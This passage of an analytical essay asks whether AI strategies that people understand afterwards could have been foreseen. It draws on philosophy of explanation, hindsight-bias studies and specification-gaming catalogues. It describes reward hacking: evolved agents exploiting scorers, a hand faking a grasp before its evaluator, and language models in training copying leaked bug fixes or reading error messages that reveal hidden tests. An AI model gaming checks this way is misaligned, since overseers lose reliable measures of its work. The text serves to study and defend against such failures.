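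OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the problem to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in two others. OpenAI revised 14 more. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported three withdrawals, and said about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried most about the larger part of the collection, which no computer had checked.

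Understanding lagged further behind. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Another mathematician told reporters that he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had sent them. But the quality of the writing varied, and poorly written mathematics may still be teachable. OpenAI promised clearer papers, and workshops on understanding major results by AI.

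A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Its model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that mathematicians were still trying to follow the proof two months later.

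They also had to find out exactly what the computer had checked. Lean checks a proof against a formal statement, and people then have to compare both with the written paper. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) points out that the formal statement may not capture the intended claim, and that the written argument may differ from the formal one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) gives examples from OpenAI's proof. In one, the formal version assumes that certain functions are smoother than the paper requires, so the Lean check does not establish the result as the paper states it.

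The solution may still be correct despite this mismatch. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led a study of the problem, thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI has suggested that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, a mathematician who works through the paper may understand one proof while the computer has verified another.

Disagreement about what a result means is more serious. On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underpins particle physics, "exists" in the mathematical sense. A committee of physicists later released the Lean code and then, in late November, the 1,147-page manuscript. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile blog post, argues that the proof establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes. If that is right, the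 computer-checked proof is valid but establishes less than people wanted.

Even when a computer checks every step of a proof, a person still has to understand the formal statement well enough to judge whether it expresses the intended claim. Otherwise, an AI could satisfy the checker without proving the intended theorem, much as the boat scored points in the game without finishing the race.

### Who has to understand, and how quickly

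"Humans can understand it" could refer to most people, to specialists or to a single expert. Muggleton and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by specifying the group, *S*, in their definition. The four grandmasters in the AlphaZero study are among the best players in the world, so their success shows little about what club players could learn. For safety, the people who decide whether to accept a strategy need to understand it, so an explanation that only a few experts outside their company can follow is of no use to them.

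Even specialists may be competent to assess only a small part of a large release. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty of OpenAI's manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a formal check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He warned that mathematicians would need time to accept the results.

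Whether a strategy counts as understood can depend on how much time is allowed. Move 37 would have counted as not understood if the test had ended on the evening of the game. A reader who can understand any one manuscript may also not have time to understand them all. If each of the 722 manuscripts took an expert a week, one person would need about 14 years. The summaries alone fill around 40 pages, which one mathematician found overwhelming.

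People could save time by asking the AI to explain its strategy. There is no good reason to forbid this, since students routinely learn from teachers who know more than they do. But the explanation has to be clear enough to learn from. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), a study in Michie's tradition, concluded that explanations by language models did "not yet suffice" for teaching people a strategy for active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to ask about. Newer models may do better. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, so they can find out why their ideas fail.

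The explanation also has to describe the strategy that the AI actually uses, and the Navier–Stokes paper shows that a written account can differ from the proof it accompanies. A second AI system can help find such differences. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* reports that OpenAI's Astra model also flagged the mismatch that the paper describes. Outside groups began using AI agents to derive explanations from the Yang–Mills code within hours of its release. These explanations do not rely on an account from the system that produced the proof, though similar models may make similar mistakes.

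People can also test an explanation by using it on new cases, as Michie proposed. If they perform better than people who never saw it, the explanation must contain something true and useful, whoever wrote it. But it could still be incomplete. The householder could learn to build working air conditioners from instructions that never mention the gas is poisonous.

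## Whether a strategy that is understood could have been predicted

If people can explain why a strategy worked, it seems anyone who had known the same things earlier could have predicted it. The legibility claim would then imply the anticipation claim. Philosophers of science debated a general version of this idea in the 1950s and 1960s, mostly with examples from physics and medicine.

### Hempel's thesis

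Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, treated an explanation as an argument. The premises are particular facts and general laws, and the conclusion is the event to be explained. In one example, somebody plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, and the mercury drops briefly before it rises. It drops because the glass warms and expands first, which leaves more room for the mercury. It rises once the heat reaches it, because mercury expands much more than glass does.

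A person who knew these facts and laws beforehand could have predicted the drop. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is fully adequate only if its premises "could have served as a basis for predicting" the event. On their view, explanation and prediction are the same argument, differing only in whether the person already knows that the event happened.

Hempel and Oppenheim recognised that everyday explanations often fail this test, and called such explanations incomplete. For example, people say that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed, but nobody could have predicted the accident from the speed and the burst tyre alone.

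Explanations of reward hacking usually omit how training arrived at the strategy. For example, "The boat circled because the targets reappear" is a good explanation of what the boat was doing, but it leaves out how the agent came to try the lagoon and why training settled on that spot rather than another way to collect points.

### Syphilis and paresis

The philosopher Michael Scriven objected that some good explanations could not have served as predictions. His best-known example is paresis, a late form of syphilis. Only people with untreated syphilis get it, so syphilis seems to explain why a patient has paresis. But only about 25 percent of untreated latent cases lead to paresis, according to Salmon's *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* (1989). A doctor should therefore predict that a patient with untreated latent syphilis will not develop it.

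In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel replied that syphilis alone does not explain paresis, because paresis so rarely follows it. Otherwise, buying a ticket would explain why a man won the Irish sweepstakes.

Hempel used skin cancer to illustrate what a fuller explanation would include. Strong ultraviolet radiation gives some people skin cancer but not others. Suppose those who get cancer have a particular sensitivity to radiation. Then the exposure and the sensitivity together explain the cancer, and a doctor who knew about both could have predicted it. But if the only test for the sensitivity is to see whether radiation causes cancer, no doctor could have known about the sensitivity before the cancer appeared.

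Hempel called explanations like this "self-evidencing", because the event being explained is an essential part of the evidence for the explanation. He argued that they are not circular, since anyone who asks why something happened already accepts that it did. In a similar example from Scriven, engineers attribute the collapse of a bridge to metal fatigue. They can find signs of fatigue and rule out other causes, but they know the fatigue was severe enough to bring down the bridge only because the bridge fell.

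Salmon thought Hempel was right about explanations from which the event follows with certainty, but only because the point is almost trivial in those cases. For explanations based on statistical laws, he found the paresis example "quite telling". Salmon (1977) had also suggested that, on one reading of Hempel's account, a statistical explanation need not make the event highly probable. Douglas writes in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* that most philosophers had abandoned the thesis by the late 1960s.

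Even if Hempel was right, his thesis does not show that a legible strategy could have been anticipated. It concerns what people could have predicted if they had known everything in the explanation, while the anticipation claim concerns what they can work out before the search. Hempel accepted that people may learn a crucial fact only through the event.

### One loophole among many

Knowing why a loophole worked does not show that anyone could have picked it out beforehand from those the agent never used. Suppose a scorer has 30 weaknesses and an agent exploits three of them. In each case, the explanation is clear: the scorer gave points for one thing without checking another. But the same explanation fits the other 27 weaknesses. A forecaster who predicts that the agent will leave each weakness alone is right 90 percent of the time but misses all three that it exploits.

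Hempel would say that something must distinguish the three. Perhaps the agent happened to try them early in training, and the reward then reinforced them. If so, the developers might learn this only from the rollouts. In NetHack, earlier algorithms had not used the mould trick in the same environment, so the flaw in the scorer cannot fully explain it. The later agent must have differed in some relevant way, and the clearest evidence of this was that it found the trick.

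An explanation can also be too general to single out one strategy. Later in the same essay, Hempel discusses a slip of the pen by Sigmund Freud, who wrote a date in October among his notes for September. Freud explained the slip as a wish that a patient due in October would come sooner. Hempel pointed out that even if slips always express a strong wish of this kind, it follows only that Freud would make *some* slip expressing the wish, and many other slips would have done so. He called this a partial explanation. The explanation that an agent goes wherever points are easiest to get is partial in the same way. It accounts for the class of failure, but that class includes many strategies besides circling in a lagoon.

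Partial knowledge may still be enough to act on. Penicillin prevents paresis, so a doctor can treat every patient with syphilis without predicting which of them would have developed paresis. A developer could likewise repair all 30 weaknesses without predicting which three the agent would use, though she would have to find them first.

### Finding and checking

Sometimes all the facts that explain a strategy were available beforehand. From the start, anyone could have looked up that CoastRunners awarded points for targets. Predicting the strategy still required working out what an agent would do under those rules, and finding an answer can be much harder than checking it.

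For example, which of these numbers add up to exactly 1,360?

137, 211, 268, 349, 402, 487, 553, 618

Each of the eight numbers is either included or left out, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible selections. Only 137 + 268 + 402 + 553 works. A reader can check that sum with three additions, and then nothing is left to explain, even if she had searched for some time without finding it.

Every extra number doubles the possible selections. With 40 numbers there are about 1.1 trillion, and a computer trying a million a second would need almost 13 days to try them all. With 60 numbers it would need about 36,500 years, yet a person could check a proposed answer with at most 59 additions. Cleverer methods skip most of the selections, but nobody knows a method that is fast for every puzzle of this kind.

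Such problems belong to a class called NP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. In the puzzle, the question is whether any selection adds up to the target, and the proof is a selection that does. The class P contains the problems that a computer can *solve* quickly. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems outside P, but no one has proved it.

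A loophole in a scorer can have the same structure. The rules of the environment are like the list of numbers, and a high-scoring strategy is like a selection with the required sum. Anyone can run the strategy and see the score. Finding it beforehand may take a person far too long, but an agent that makes millions of attempts may find it without being clever.

This shows that people *can* understand a strategy they had no practical chance of predicting, but not that the lagoon was such a strategy. NP concerns how the difficulty of the hardest cases grows with the size of the problem, and a particular scorer may be an easy case. People also don't search by trying every combination. A designer who asks where points in CoastRunners are easiest to earn has far fewer possibilities to check than one who tries every sequence of steering commands.

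The comparison also does not hold for strategies with no short explanation, such as some winning lines in chess tablebases. Understanding these strategies may be no easier than finding them.

A more serious problem for safety is that people often need to check that something is *absent*. If the target in the puzzle were 1,361, no selection would add up to it, but three additions could not prove this. A careful solver could rule out many selections at once, but she would still have to account for all 256. Similarly, a reviewer checking a plan for harmful side effects can describe one in a sentence if she thinks of it, but if she thinks of none, she still has to search for effects she hasn't considered. So it can be very hard to check that a plan is acceptable, even when it is easy to check that it achieves a high score.

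### Hindsight bias

People who know the solution to a puzzle tend to forget how many wrong turns they could have taken. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) compares this to solving a maze backwards, which hides the places where someone starting at the entrance could have got lost.

Fischhoff gave students in Israel short descriptions of real events, each with four possible outcomes. One described a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Others described a near-riot in Atlanta and two patients in therapy. Some students read only the description. Others also read a final sentence that presented one of the four outcomes as the true one. Different groups read different outcomes, so most groups read a false one. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the description.

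Students who did not know the outcome of the war gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57 percent. In two further experiments, Fischhoff asked students to ignore the outcome.

| What students who had read an outcome estimated | Average rise for that outcome, in percentage points | Comparisons in which it rose |
|---|---|---|
| How likely each outcome had been | 10.8 | 24 of 24 |
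| What they would have answered without knowing | 9.2 | 13 of 16 |
| What other students, who did not know, had answered | 8.7 | 14 of 16 |

Asking people to ignore the outcome therefore made little difference. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The description of the war mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who did not know the outcome rated the relevance of this fact 4.3 on a seven-point scale, while those who read that the British had won rated it 5.8.

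Attempts to repeat the study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found a clear effect, averaging 0.60 standard deviations. The atlas records two later attempts, from 2024 and 2025, as failures. Researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings over the past fifty years, so the general effect is better supported than this experiment.

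### "Obvious in hindsight"

A developer who calls a hack "obvious in hindsight" may mean only that she now understands it easily, and she is probably right. If she means that her team should have seen it coming, Fischhoff's results give reason to doubt her. People who know an outcome overestimate how likely they would have thought it was, and how likely others thought it was. She also can't rely on her memory of what she expected. Fischhoff describes an earlier study in which students estimated the chances of events on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. The students later remembered giving higher estimates than they actually had for the events they believed had happened.

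In Fischhoff's first experiment, learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds that students assigned to it. Doubling the odds of an event with a 5 percent chance raises its probability to about 10 percent, so it would still seem unlikely. But all the students were shown the four possible outcomes. An AI's designer has no such list and may never have thought of the hack that the AI uses. The gap between foresight and hindsight could be much larger for her, though these experiments did not measure it.

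Hindsight bias also doesn't show that an outcome was unpredictable. People may overrate how predictable an event was even when it was quite predictable, as with the toy boat race whose designers built in the loophole. It can also be reasonable to change one's mind after learning what happened. *Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff's later look back at his research, separates the bias from "the genuine learning that can come with knowing what happened".

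Disputes about blame have the same difficulty. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public of an earthquake that killed 300 people. An appeal court later acquitted the scientists. *Looking Backward and Forward* (Bernstein, 2016) treats the conviction as an example of hindsight bias. To judge what the group should have known, one would want to know what equally expert people would have concluded from the same evidence without hearing about the earthquake. Neither the deaths nor the existence of the bias can settle that.

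AI developers could run that kind of test when they discover a new exploit, but they would have to do it before news of the exploit spread. They could describe the training environment to engineers who have not heard about the exploit and ask them to list the likely hacks. If most of the engineers name it, the original team probably could have foreseen it. If almost none do, it was not obvious.

### Strategies people can predict but not explain

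The second half of Hempel's thesis was that every adequate prediction could also serve as an explanation. He was less sure of this half. Koplik spots, small whitish spots inside the cheeks, are an early symptom of measles. A doctor who sees them can predict a fever, but the spots don't cause the fever or explain it. Hempel thought the example was not decisive, because the spots might sometimes appear without the full disease, and he left the question open. Salmon thought other examples did refute this half of the thesis. Long before Newton, sailors predicted the tides from the position and phase of the moon, with no idea what connected the two.

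People could predict an AI's strategy in the same way. An engineer who had watched ten agents develop the same odd manoeuvre in ten similar games could reasonably predict that an eleventh agent would develop it in a new game. She would have foreseen a concrete strategy, which is one of the finer grades of anticipation, even if she had no idea why the manoeuvre earned points.

Someone who foresees a concrete strategy must understand it at least well enough to follow its steps, since otherwise she could not have described it in enough detail to recognise it. It follows that people who cannot follow a strategy's steps even when shown them could not have foreseen it at that level of detail. They might still have predicted the result, as a beginner can predict that a chess engine will win.

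Understanding a strategy afterwards does not by itself show that people could have predicted it. They could have done so only if they had enough information before the search and could feasibly have worked out the strategy from it in the time they had. For the CoastRunners boat, they had enough information. They may well have been able to work out its strategy in time, but nobody recorded an attempt.

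Douglas doesn't want to revive Hempel's thesis, but she proposes a looser connection between explanation and prediction. She argues that explanations are valuable in science because they help people generate *new* predictions. On this view, understanding the boat's strategy is little evidence of whether OpenAI could have predicted it, but it should help designers predict the next agent that finds an easy source of points. If so, people who have studied explanations of many hacks should be better at spotting loopholes in environments they haven't seen before.

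## What the catalogues of specification gaming show

Researchers have published long lists of past hacks, and designers can learn from the explanations. People also cite these lists as evidence that AI strategies in general are hard to foresee but easy to understand afterwards. They argue that most of the cases surprised their designers but are obvious in hindsight. The strength of that evidence depends on how cases got into the lists.

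### The two main collections

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, started her list in 2018 by combining several existing ones. Anyone can submit a case through an online form, and *Specification gaming examples in AI* says the list was meant to be comprehensive and up to date. It had about 60 cases by April 2020, according to Krakovna and colleagues. Later counts are only slightly higher. AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence* mentions more than 70, and a copy of the spreadsheet, published as *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 74 lines, including at least one that is not a case.

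The list includes only clear hacks, and deciding which ones are clear takes judgement. In one easy case, researchers who wanted a robot to stack a red Lego block on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it turned the block upside down. Krakovna and colleagues put this at one end of a spectrum of unexpected solutions and AlphaGo's Move 37 at the other, and wrote that they had no objective way to separate the two kinds. Krakovna told AI Impacts that whether a language model gamed a task or simply failed at it can also be a judgement call.

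The second collection comes from digital evolution, in which a program keeps a population of candidate designs and copies the best-scoring ones with small random changes over many generations. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked researchers on the field's mailing lists for anecdotes. They chose 32 of the 90 submissions and called the result a "greatest hits" collection. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, so most of the accounts are first-hand.

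Some anecdotes in this collection are about specification gaming, where the search exploited a badly chosen score or a bug, but many are about solutions that were better than the researchers expected or that resembled something in nature.

The cases in both collections involve game-playing agents, simulated robots and evolved programs, and most are now dated. Rogero describes early examples of this kind as simple ways to game simple metrics. *RH-Detect* (2026) merges several newer collections of reward hacks under one set of labels.

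### Ten cases compared

The table below compares ten cases. Surprise is "stated" if the account says the designers were surprised, and "implied" if it says or suggests they expected something else. The next column gives an earlier case that worked in a similar way, whether or not the designers knew about it. "General" means the designers had only broad warnings, such as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it.

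| Case | Surprise | Earlier warning | How people found it | Cause known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual creatures bred for speed grew tall and fell over (Sims, 1994) | Implied | General | Not stated | Yes |
| Creatures bred for jumping somersaulted instead (Krcah) | Stated | Sims's creatures | High scores, then watching | Yes |
| A program-repair system deleted the files containing the right answers (GenProg) | Implied | General | Perfect scores, then inspection | Yes |
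| Networks meant to learn which foods were poisonous ignored the food (Ellefsen) | Stated | General | The networks had almost no connections | Yes |
| Digital organisms stopped reproducing during a test (Ofria) | Stated | General | Reproduction rates rose | Yes |
| A tic-tac-toe player crashed its opponents (1997) | Not stated | General | Many wins, explained later | Yes |
| Aircraft-braking software broke a force calculation (Feldt, 1997) | Implied | Sims's creatures | Suspiciously good scores | Yes |
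| A simulated hand only appeared to grasp an object (2017) | Not stated | General | Not stated | Yes |
| A Q*bert player collected points on blinking platforms (2018) | Implied | CoastRunners | Watching | No |
| A circuit relied on parts outside its main circuit (Thompson) | Implied | None mentioned | Disabling those parts | Partly |

Krakovna and colleagues retell the case of the hand, and the other nine are in Lehman and colleagues' collection. Eight of the ten causes are known, but that doesn't show what share of hacks people can explain, because hard cases were deliberately included in the table.

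Whether anyone had warned of a failure depends on how broadly one describes it. Goodhart's law covers almost every hack in the table, but it would not have led Feldt to check his simulator for numbers that were too large. Sims's experience was closer to Feldt's problem, since some of his swimming creatures had exploited errors in simulated physics by twitching small body parts very fast.

### Understanding one exploit and missing the next

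Karl Sims bred virtual creatures made of blocks and scored them on their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movements but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of which added a somersault to travel further. A 20-metre tower moves its centre about 10 metres sideways as it topples, which averages about 1 metre per second over ten seconds. Sims fixed this by letting the creatures settle before scoring began.

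Peter Krcah built on this work with creatures bred for jumping. At first he scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and a few grew into tall towers and stood still. He changed the score to the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground, so that a motionless tower would gain nothing. The next experiments produced creatures with a few large blocks on top of a long pole. They kicked off and fell head first, which swung the foot of the pole into the air, and some scored nearly ten times better than before without jumping.

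Krcah understood the towers well enough to design a score that stopped rewarding them, but he did not foresee what it would reward instead. Similarly, Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster by testing each mutant separately and removing any that reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when given those inputs.

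Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but some organisms began performing the tasks that speed up reproduction only some of the time. An organism that performed such a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test and could then reproduce faster. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking each organism's ancestors and removing any organism that would have reproduced faster than they did.

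In another case, William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search placed every atom at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their model, but the next result broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

In these three cases, understanding one hack did not help people enough to foresee others. But sometimes a single repair worked. In Ellefsen's experiment, edible and poisonous items always alternated, so the networks only had to reverse their last result. Once the researchers shuffled the items, the trick stopped working. If an explanation helps a designer avoid her next loophole altogether, the catalogues won't include that success because she has no surprise to report.

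Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected. The anecdotes are therefore evidence of what designers expected, not of what they could have foreseen. None of the ten accounts describes designers who searched hard for loopholes before the run and failed to find the one the system used.

### Explanations that took work

A reader of either collection usually learns in a few sentences what a system did and why it worked, though the designers often had to investigate before they could write those sentences.

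Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to develop software that would brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. A search for bugs in the algorithm found none, so suspicion fell on the physics simulator. The software was applying a force so large that the computer could not store the number, which rolled over to zero. The scorer then registered no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

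The tic-tac-toe case comes from a student tournament at the University of Texas at Austin, where programs had to get five in a row on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. Anyone watching could see the move, but to understand why it won, they had to know what was happening inside the opposing programs. Those programs enlarged their record of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed.

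Babak Hodjat's team had the opposite problem, a good solution that looked like a hack. Their system solved a signal-routing task with fewer rules than they thought possible. They tested the solution on every possible case, expecting to expose a bug in the scoring. It passed them all, but the team didn't understand how it worked until they read the code carefully and found that it relied on the order in which the software evaluated its rules.

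Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent trained from human feedback to grasp an object with a simulated hand. The agent placed the hand between the camera and the object, so the human evaluator thought it had succeeded. The explanation is obvious to anyone who knows where the hand was. But the evaluator saw it from only one angle and misjudged whether the agent had grasped the object, even though the result is usually the easiest thing to judge.

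These cases complicate the legibility claim, because a recording of the behaviour may not be enough to understand a strategy. People may also need a second camera angle, the simulator's code or the chance to run experiments. Catalogue readers get the finished explanation, so an entry can be easy to understand even if the case was hard to explain.

### Cases that remained puzzling

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, used an evolutionary method to train agents on Atari games. In Q*bert, where the player hops between platforms, one agent completed the first level and then kept jumping around, seemingly at random. The game did not move on to the next level, but the platforms started blinking and the agent quickly gained close to a million points. The previous best score was about 24,000. The researchers found this by watching the agent play, and wrote that it happened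 "for a reason unknown to us".

The exploit was also unreliable. The same agent got a low score in 22 of 30 evaluation runs, which began from slightly different conditions. At that rate, someone who watched only five runs would have about a 21 percent chance of missing the exploit. Two other training runs with the same settings produced agents that averaged about 16,700 and 5,100 points, compared with 263,000 for this one. Even someone who knew about the bug could not have been sure that an agent would learn to exploit it in a given training run.

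People could tell that the result was not normal play and could roughly follow the steps, but they did not know why the steps worked. The original developers of Q*bert had not known about the bug, although they had worked on a different version of the game.

Another Q*bert exploit has two simple explanations. The agent jumps off a platform when an enemy is next to it, and the enemy follows and dies. Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that the agent loses a life but gains enough points to earn another. Lehman and colleagues, whose co-authors include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, wrote that a known bug stops the game from counting the lost life. Either explanation would make a reader feel she understood the trick, but the two differ on why the agent can repeat it.

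Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to set the connections on a reprogrammable chip so that it would tell a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. After 5,000 generations the circuit did this perfectly. When he disabled the parts of the chip that were not connected to the main circuit, assuming they did nothing, performance got worse. The circuit also worked only at the temperatures in his lab and depended on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip.

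Lehman and colleagues attribute the effect of the disconnected parts to "some type of subtle electromagnetic coupling". This phrase names the kind of cause but doesn't explain how the circuit used it. A list limited to clear hacks might leave this case out, because the circuit did what Thompson asked, at least in his lab.

The evolved radio that Amodei and colleagues mention is easier to explain, but the explanation depends on a nearby computer whose signals the circuit picked up. An engineer who had a complete diagram of the circuit but didn't know about the computer would have missed the most important fact. A diagram of the connections in Thompson's chip would likewise leave out the physical effects that the chip relied on.

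A reader's comment on *Specification gaming examples in AI* quotes a similar puzzle from Krakovna's list. An agent learned to move so that the monsters in its simulated world never fired at it. Even when a fireball had started to form, the agent's movements made it disappear. The quoted passage aptly compares this to having superpowers, but does not explain why the movements had this effect.

These cases show that researchers can publish a strategy, and even measure how often it works, before anyone has explained it. They don't prove that any of the strategies is beyond human understanding, and somebody with the right version of Q*bert's code could probably find the bug.

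### How cases drop out before they reach a list

The catalogues include only the failures of foresight, not its successes. If a designer foresees a loophole and closes it before training, no agent ever exploits it and there is no hack to report. The mailing-list appeal for Lehman's collection increased this imbalance by asking for surprises. Just as a list of plane crashes can't be used to work out how often planes crash, a collection of surprises can't be used to estimate how often designers are surprised.

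The catalogues also omit hacks that nobody noticed. People noticed several of the hacks in the table because the scores were implausibly high. In the GenProg case, one program deleted the files containing the ideal output, and the scorer then gave perfect scores to that program and all the others in its generation. A hack that raised scores by 5 percent might have looked like ordinary progress.

Sometimes only an expert can recognise a bad result. Marc Schoenauer's team used an evolutionary algorithm to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. They were delighted with the high scores until a specialist saw that the proposed layouts were chaotic piles of rock that no geologist would accept.

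Unexplained hacks also make poor catalogue entries. A developer who cannot say how an agent got its score can hardly call the result a clear hack, and may just restart the run. Lehman and colleagues write that researchers often treat odd results as obstacles, fixing the bugs and refocusing the experiments. Most such results were never published and survived only as stories researchers told each other.

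This filter has exceptions. Thompson's circuit and the Q*bert bug are well known partly because they are puzzling, but each also produced an impressive result, a perfect circuit in one case and a record score in the other. An unexplained run with a mediocre score gives people less reason to report it. When editors choose 32 anecdotes out of 90, partly for their entertainment value, a hack with a short, funny explanation has an advantage.

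### A legible list from a less legible world

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a group of training environments contains 1,000 loopholes that agents would exploit if they could. Designers foresee and close 600 of them, and agents exploit the other 400. Experts could easily explain 200 of those hacks, but could not explain the other 200 even with plenty of time.

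Hacks that are easy to explain are also easier to notice and more likely to be submitted:

| | Easy to explain | Hard to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited by agents | 200 | 200 |
| Noticed by developers | 100 | 20 |
| Submitted to the list | 50 | 0 |

In this example, designers foresaw 60 percent of the loopholes, and experts could find no explanation for half of the hacks that agents used. But all 50 entries on the list surprised their designers and are easy to explain, so a reader could easily get the false impression that designers foresee no loopholes and that people can understand every hack.

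The same list could also result if there were only 50 loopholes, designers foresaw none of them, and every hack was easy to explain and someone noticed and submitted it. A reader could not tell from the entries which situation had produced the list.

The problem does not go away if a few hard cases get through. Let *E* be the number of easy hacks that agents use and *H* the number of hard ones. Let *a* be the chance that an easy hack reaches the list, and *b* the chance that a hard one does. The expected numbers on the list are then *aE* and *bH*, so the easy share of the list is roughly

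*aE* / (*aE* + *bH*).

In the example, *E* and *H* are both 200, *a* is 25 percent and *b* is zero, which makes the share 100 percent. If *b* were 1 percent, the list would have two hard cases among 52, and the easy share would still be 96 percent. That resembles the real collections, which have a few famous puzzles among many cases with short explanations. But if *a* and *b* were equal, the same list would mean that only about 4 percent of all hacks were hard to explain. The conclusion depends on *a* and *b*, neither of which anyone has measured.

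### What the cases are good evidence for

The lists are most useful for claims that a few well-documented cases can settle. They show that competent designers do not always foresee what their systems will do, and that people can fully understand a strategy afterwards even if they failed to foresee it, as Krcah did with his somersaulting creatures.

The catalogues also support the claim that many researchers have been surprised by their systems. The 32 anecdotes in Lehman's collection represent the work of more than 50 researchers, many of them specialists who had built their own systems. Lehman and colleagues think digital evolution probably surprises people most often because researchers select for something other than what they intended. This is a judgement based on experience, not a measured frequency.

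Researchers cannot tell from the lists what share of strategies designers foresee, or what share people can understand. For that, they would need to know how many loopholes designers closed beforehand and how many hacks nobody noticed or explained. A longer list collected in the same way would have the same gaps.

A random sample of rollouts would be more informative, as long as reviewers examined those with ordinary scores as carefully as those with extraordinary scores and counted the ones they could not explain. Even then, some hacks could fool the reviewers, as the simulated hand fooled its evaluator.

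## What checks and forecasts made before training find and miss

The catalogues list hacks that somebody has already noticed. Some developers now search all their training environments for loopholes before a run, and some researchers record forecasts that later results can prove wrong. This evidence is less selective because people choose what to examine before they know what will happen.

### A search that ran until it found nothing

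*MiMo-V2.6*, a technical paper from October 2026, describes how the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi trained a family of language models. About two-thirds of the reinforcement learning tasks involved coding. In a typical coding task, the model receives an old version of a public software project with a bug and earns reward if its repair passes a set of tests.

The project's programmers have often already published the real fix for the bug. In early experiments, models looked for it, some by reading a newer release of the software and others by reading the public discussion of the bug. Their fixes could then pass the tests even though the models had not worked them out.

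The staff knew about this kind of failure before the main run. They deleted leftover files that gave away the answer, removed the part of each project's history that came after the bug, and restricted internet access.

Next they used a "hack agent", an AI system that searched the cleaned environments for exploits. They gave it examples of the hacks they knew about and let it look for others. It found many that they had not seen in training and that their cleaning had not covered. They blocked those and ran the agent again, and it found more. They repeated this until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment.

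The staff had foreseen the type of failure but missed many of the specific strategies within it. The hack agent's discoveries don't count as human foresight, but they show that people can understand a strategy well enough to block it before the model in training uses it.

The final clean round shows only that this agent had run out of exploits. Xiaomi warns that the model keeps changing as it trains, so it may discover shortcuts that the search missed. Staff therefore kept auditing rollouts throughout the run. On many coding tasks, a grading model also compared the attempts and set the reward to zero when it confirmed that one relied on a leaked or outside answer.

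Confirmed hacks stayed below 2 percent of logged rollouts for both versions of the model. Each training step used about 25,000 rollouts, so even this low rate could mean up to about 500 hacks per step if it applies to all rollouts.

The figure also doesn't measure how well the early search worked. It leaves out hacks the grader missed, and the zero rewards would have discouraged those it caught. To measure what the search contributed, Xiaomi would need a comparison run without it.

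### Fixes made during a run

In *Avalon-M1*, published a month later, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) give a much fuller account of what turned up during training. Their company, General Reasoning, trained a language model to work as a small organisation. One copy of the model acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists, and they all share the same reward.

The team audited the environments before launch and then kept auditing them using the rollouts. It ran a round every one to three days, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions. It looked for warning signs such as a large group of sessions with identical scores. It also reconstructed what the three best sessions in each environment had submitted, to see what the work really did.

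During the run, the team made 305 fixes in 114 repositories of code that define the environments. Many of these fixes dealt with ordinary faults, such as crashes, impossible tasks and wrong grading, rather than reward hacks. The problems that the team classed as reward hacks fell into six groups, and some repositories had more than one.

| Failure class | Example | Repositories fixed |
|---|---|---|
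| Feedback gives away the answer | Error messages that name the hidden tests | 60 |
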